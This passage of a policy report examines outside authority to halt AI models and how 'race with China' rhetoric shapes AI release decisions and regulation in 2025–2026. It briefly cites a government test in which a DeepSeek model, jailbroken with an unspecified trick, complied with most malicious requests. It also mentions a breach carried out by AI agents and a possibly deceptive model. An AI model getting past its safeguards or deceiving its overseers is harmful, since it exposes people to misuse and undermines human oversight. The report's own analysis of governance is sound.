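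The breach at Hugging Face also drew attention in Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those models in an emergency, according to Lieu's office. Moran has also proposed requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, but neither bill is law.

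Authorities can act most easily when a few companies supply most users. In June the government had to write to only one company, while the AI Office had to contact more than 30 just to ask for missing summaries of training data. When competition brings in new suppliers, customers have more alternatives, but regulators must supervise more companies, some of which may be abroad or may have released models that nobody can recall.

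### Rating two cases

In April 2026, Rost proposed a scale for rating whether outsiders have mechanisms with enough authority to correct, constrain or halt an AI system.

- Strong: working institutions meet the requirement.
- Adequate: they largely meet it, and the gaps are minor.
- Strained: they partly meet it, but have weaknesses that only reform can remove.
- Failing: they do not meet its core, and no working mechanism exists that could.

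The June export order rates as "strained" on this scale. It halted two live models within hours, so a mechanism exists, but its legal basis is doubtful, it has no published standard, and it cannot restrict a foreign developer's model with the same abilities. By comparison, Rost rated sentencing tools "adequate", and courts restricted those through ordinary legal procedures that they can use again. One could still argue for "adequate" here because the order worked.

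By the same test, the White House Accord rates as "failing" even if every company keeps its promises, because it gives no outsider the authority to halt a model. It could move up to "strained" if the standards due in January require companies to act on their auditors' findings. The rating covers only outside correction, so an agreement rated "failing" may still improve safety by making companies look harder for their own faults.

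### Authority to refuse and the speed of release

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit an action while doing so can still change the outcome. They want every developer and user of advanced AI to answer publicly who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer should name a person, a date and a number, and state whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop.

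They present this as a question of who controls the speed of AI development and do not ask anyone to slow down. A company can publish its answers without waiting for its rivals or revealing what its models can do. They examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

Clear authority to refuse could even help a company deploy faster. Managers can approve a release sooner if they know which tests matter, who decides and how they will stop the system if something goes wrong. In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge the severity of the Amazon researchers' finding, and they spent more than two weeks resolving the dispute while customers had no access. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If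 they had agreed on one before the release, Fable 5 might have stayed online or returned within days.

The argument depends on reviewers using their authority. A reviewer who can say no will sometimes delay a product, so a company afraid of losing customers might appoint someone who almost never objects. It would release products quickly because nobody was checking them properly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and how long they spend checking a system compared with building it.

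## How talk of a race affects release decisions and regulation

Officials with the power to stop an AI system may hesitate because they believe their country is in a race. Competition can exist without that belief. Airlines, for example, compete for passengers without any of them winning for good, and they still accept safety inspections. Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one company or country will win, which makes every week of testing look like a week lost to a rival.

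Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety, in addition to any harm a real race might do. If they were right, a politician or executive can increase the pressure on developers by talking of a race, even when no rival has released anything new.

### The argument from the race

The case against slowing down usually runs as follows:

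1. AI development has a finish line, such as the first system that outperforms people at most mental work.
2. Whoever gets there first will keep a lasting advantage.
3. A rival, usually China, will not slow down.
4. Slowing down is therefore more dangerous than continuing at full speed.

The best reason to expect the AI race to have a lasting winner is that AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead at the right moment could grow until nobody can catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that ideas like this became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release.

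Even some people who want the United States to win doubt that the race has a finish line. In *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic (2026) objects that the word "race" falsely suggests one side can win for good, and says it expects a continuing contest. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a matter of market share that a country can later lose.

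Anthropic's case for a lasting advantage rests on computing power. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power also lets a company run more experiments, which should help it discover better methods sooner. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models.

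Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI advantages disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for them. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, according to a 2025 report Abiri cites. However, a gap in test scores does not show how many months ahead a country is or whether it has a military advantage. If a lead lasts only months, dropping safety rules to extend it gains little, but a country that pauses for a few months could also lose its lead. That loss matters most if the leader could have used those months to do something its rival could not undo.

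Some evidence suggests that China would not slow down. Its government rejected the idea in September 2026, and its labs disclose little about safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In American government tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But a lab with weak safeguards might still obey a limit its government imposed, and a country that refuses to slow down alone might accept an agreement that binds both sides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals can each prefer to race if the other races and to hold back if the other does.

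Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion depends on comparing two dangers. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophic AI accident from 10% to 6% but raise the chance that a hostile government takes the lead from 20% to 30%. Slowing down is then safer only if the accident would be more than 2.5 times as bad as the hostile lead. If the hostile government slowed down too, its chance of taking the lead might not rise, and then slowing down would be safer however bad a hostile lead would be.

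One argument for staying ahead in AI is that a hostile country's lead would threaten security. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Mythos, the Chinese government could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else had such a tool. It also warns that powerful AI could let an authoritarian government repress people without needing large numbers of police and officials. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese rivals, but people with no stake in the company could reasonably share these concerns.

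The race argument supports fast research much better than it supports fast release. A company can spend a month testing a finished model before release and still have the most capable model in the world. Early release can shorten a lead, because rivals can train their own models on the released model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by doing this on a large scale. Late release does have some strategic disadvantage, because a model has no users while it is being tested, and Anthropic expects countries to compete over how widely they use and export AI as well as over how capable it is.

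### Whether China is running the same race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further than the 2018 warning. According to Transformer, he calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it misrepresents what China is doing and could become self-fulfilling.

The evidence comes mostly from Chinese policy. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The government has not centralised the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI but doesn't commit the country to any of them.

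Transformer's article does not independently support Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because it draws on a forthcoming paper that the article's author wrote with him, Transformer's editor and another researcher. According to the article's disclosure, Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports the centre where the author works. The foundation also funded two research organisations that the article connects with the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips, so its money has gone to people on both sides of this dispute. Abiri teaches law at Peking University and is also affiliated with Yale and Singapore Management University.

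Government plans may not be the best guide to what Chinese companies will do. The heads of several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, though their companies invest far less than American labs. The companies are also close behind American labs. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

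Chinese companies also release models often. The Internet Governance Project lists several releases from the summer of 2026. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 briefly ranked as the best open-weight model, and its low price attracted business customers. Moonshot AI followed on 16 July with Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, and DeepSeek replaced its older models ten days later.

American developers therefore face real Chinese competition, whether or not anyone is racing to build AGI first. A company that cuts its prices to win customers puts pressure on its rivals even if it has no interest in building AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism applies to the claim that two governments are racing for a single decisive prize, the claim politicians use to argue that a pause would endanger the country.

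Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, describes how talk of an AI race could help create one. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 never mentioned the United States, and it appeared when many countries were publishing AI strategies. But American officials and commentators interpreted it as the start of a new Cold War. In 2018 journalists reported on a leaked White House presentation that proposed building mobile networks with allies and excluding China. Boine thinks this probably made China more determined to develop its own technology, which seemed to confirm American fears.

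This explanation is plausible, but a case study can't show what China would have done otherwise. China's plan already aimed at world leadership before the United States reacted. The restrictions themselves could also have caused the effect, because a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips has a reason to develop its own, however American officials explain the decision.

### What people have used the race to justify

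American technology companies used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Transformer also recounts a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch.

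The argument became more specific in 2024, when California legislators considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The website is evidence that opponents thought talk of China would persuade people, but not that the argument caused the veto. California still adopted SB 53 a year later.

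President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Department of Defense. Faster purchasing could directly affect how easily AI systems can be corrected, because it encourages agencies to build AI into their work sooner. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

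Companies have used the same race to ask for very different policies:

| Who | What they argued for | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Rejecting SB 1047 | Lower costs for AI companies in which it invests |
| OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Computing power, customers and training data |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Government contracts |
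| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chip exports | More customers for its chips |

Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win the AI race, but they disagree about whether to sell AI chips to China. Belief in a race does not settle what a government should do, and a company can usually describe the race in a way that supports its business. Some of the people making these arguments may also be sincere, and Anthropic's leaders might well favour chip controls even if the company made no money from them.

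Race talk has also spread to decisions about how quickly to adopt AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a NATO summary that urges members to "win the technology adoption race". The plan calls for adopting new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and the summary describes some risks in purchasing and procedure as an inherent part of moving fast. The plan is closer to a release decision than most political speeches are, because it gives military buyers a deadline. However, it covers emerging technologies in general, and 24 months can be long enough to test a system properly.

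Governments also turned away from safety for other reasons. In late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. They wanted companies to regulate themselves so that Europe could keep a voice in "the global race of AI". Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed that the Act cover such models. Since then, the French company Mistral had become a promising AI developer, and one of its founders, a former French minister, warned that the cost of complying could put it out of business. Kraus thinks Mistral is part of the reason France changed its mind. The EU adopted rules for general-purpose models anyway.

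Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on American state AI laws warned that the country would lose the AI race without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but Abiri notes that it never became law.

Abiri also questions whether safety rules slow companies down as much as proponents of the race argument assume. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty, and some companies report that good oversight makes development smoother. But much of the research Abiri cites is about environmental regulation. It found generally small effects on competitiveness, and the effects might be larger for an AI company that releases a new model every few weeks. The burden also depends on the rule. Reporting an incident to California takes a few hours of staff time, while a mandatory three-month test could make a company lose its lead.

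Talk of a race sometimes leads governments to control AI more. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in 2022 partly because officials feared that China would reach AGI first. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced two of America's most capable models offline because it did not want foreigners to use them. The Internet Governance Project observes that talk of a race ties AI to national security and so encourages the government to review and license American models. A government that believes in a race may therefore act quickly on a fault that could help a foreign rival but do little about one that harms only its own citizens.

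### The public argument of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI was speeding up AI research, and that agents like those behind the Hugging Face breach could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. He wanted outside evaluators working inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies and, if possible, an agreement with China.

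Altman agreed the same day, as did Elon Musk, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Zuckerberg did not agree, arguing that companies already have strong reasons to make AI safe, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same.

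President Trump responded in the language of a race, telling reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins", though he accepted that guardrails were possible. The next day he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage, and called the fears about AI a hoax. He also said the government had to act prudently but would not stop an industry (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). Huang agreed and argued that laboratories could slow down voluntarily. Nvidia had a lot to lose from a slowdown. Its shares fell 3.4% that day as investors worried about lower AI spending, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*.

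China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some people in China saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Amodei had given them reason to be suspicious, because he wanted to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown. He reasons that a secure lead would let American companies take more time. A Chinese official could reasonably reply that China would be agreeing to stay behind.

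At a summit later that month, the two governments did more than their statements had suggested, agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while President Xi Jinping called for keeping it under human control. Days later, American companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. None of these agreements limits what a company may release, but they show that a leader who talks about winning a race may still accept some cooperation.

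### What changed in releases

Companies kept releasing models at a high rate, so the call for a slower pace did not lead to a general pause. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026. NDTV puts the number from the main American labs at 10 to 12 or more, including variants and updates. The two counts may define a model differently, and without figures for earlier months they don't show whether releases became more or less frequent.

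Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic released two new models in November, about two months after Amodei's essay. Anthropic's releases are compatible with his request that companies slow down without stopping, but they make the essay's effect hard to detect.

The companies that called for a slower pace held some work back. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and Anthropic delayed its next training run. On 30 November Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on later ones, except for safety work. The pause on releases is the most direct change to deployment, but in early December it was only days old and had not yet visibly stopped a launch.

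These decisions are hard to attribute to the public argument. OpenAI cited test results when it cancelled GPT-6.1, and it had already paused some work in August, before Amodei's essay. The same incidents and test results could have led executives both to call for a slower pace and to delay their own models. Still, a company might be less willing to release a deceptive model a few weeks after its chief executive publicly asked for caution.

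Based on Amodei's figures, a delay appears to use up a larger share of a company's lead over American rivals than of its lead over Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 12% of a 12-month lead over China or 23% of a 6-month lead, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. A manager deciding whether to postpone a launch may therefore have more reason to worry about American rivals, although politicians talk mostly about China.

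Trump's refusal probably affected joint rules more than individual releases. Any company can postpone its own product, but competitors that agree on a common pace may break antitrust law, and Amodei had asked Washington for an exemption. Without government support, companies can only slow down individually, which in Gan's model achieves much less than a common rule. By November, Amodei wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

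Critics of the slowdown proposal also pointed to Amodei's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves the companies' ranking favours the leader. That motive less easily explains why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, supported him, though all three might benefit if strict rules kept out smaller competitors.

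Amodei also uses a version of the race argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He hopes Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices, and believes this works best when Anthropic leads. But he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off, because he finds even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and because, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place.

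### How to measure the effect of the words

The evidence linking race talk to release decisions consists of documents and inference. Documents show who talked about a race and which policies they wanted, but rarely whether a manager released a model earlier because of such talk. The race-game experiments cannot be used to test this either, because Fernández Domingos and Han put every player in a race.

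Researchers could test the effect of race talk by giving managers the same product, known fault and expected sales, and asking whether they would release the product now or wait for a repair. Half would read that they were in a race with a rival, and half that they had a competitor in the same market. If 40% chose to release now under the neutral description and 50% under the race description, the researchers would need about 390 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also ask how much each manager would spend on a way to withdraw the product, to test whether race talk affects correction as well as speed.

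Researchers could also study real releases before and after a change in rhetoric, but they would need an event that didn't also change the competition companies faced. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American politicians talked much more about a race, but American companies also faced a stronger competitor. A president's speech would be a better event if no rival had released anything important that week. Researchers could then check whether companies shortened tests they had already scheduled, provided the companies shared their original plans.
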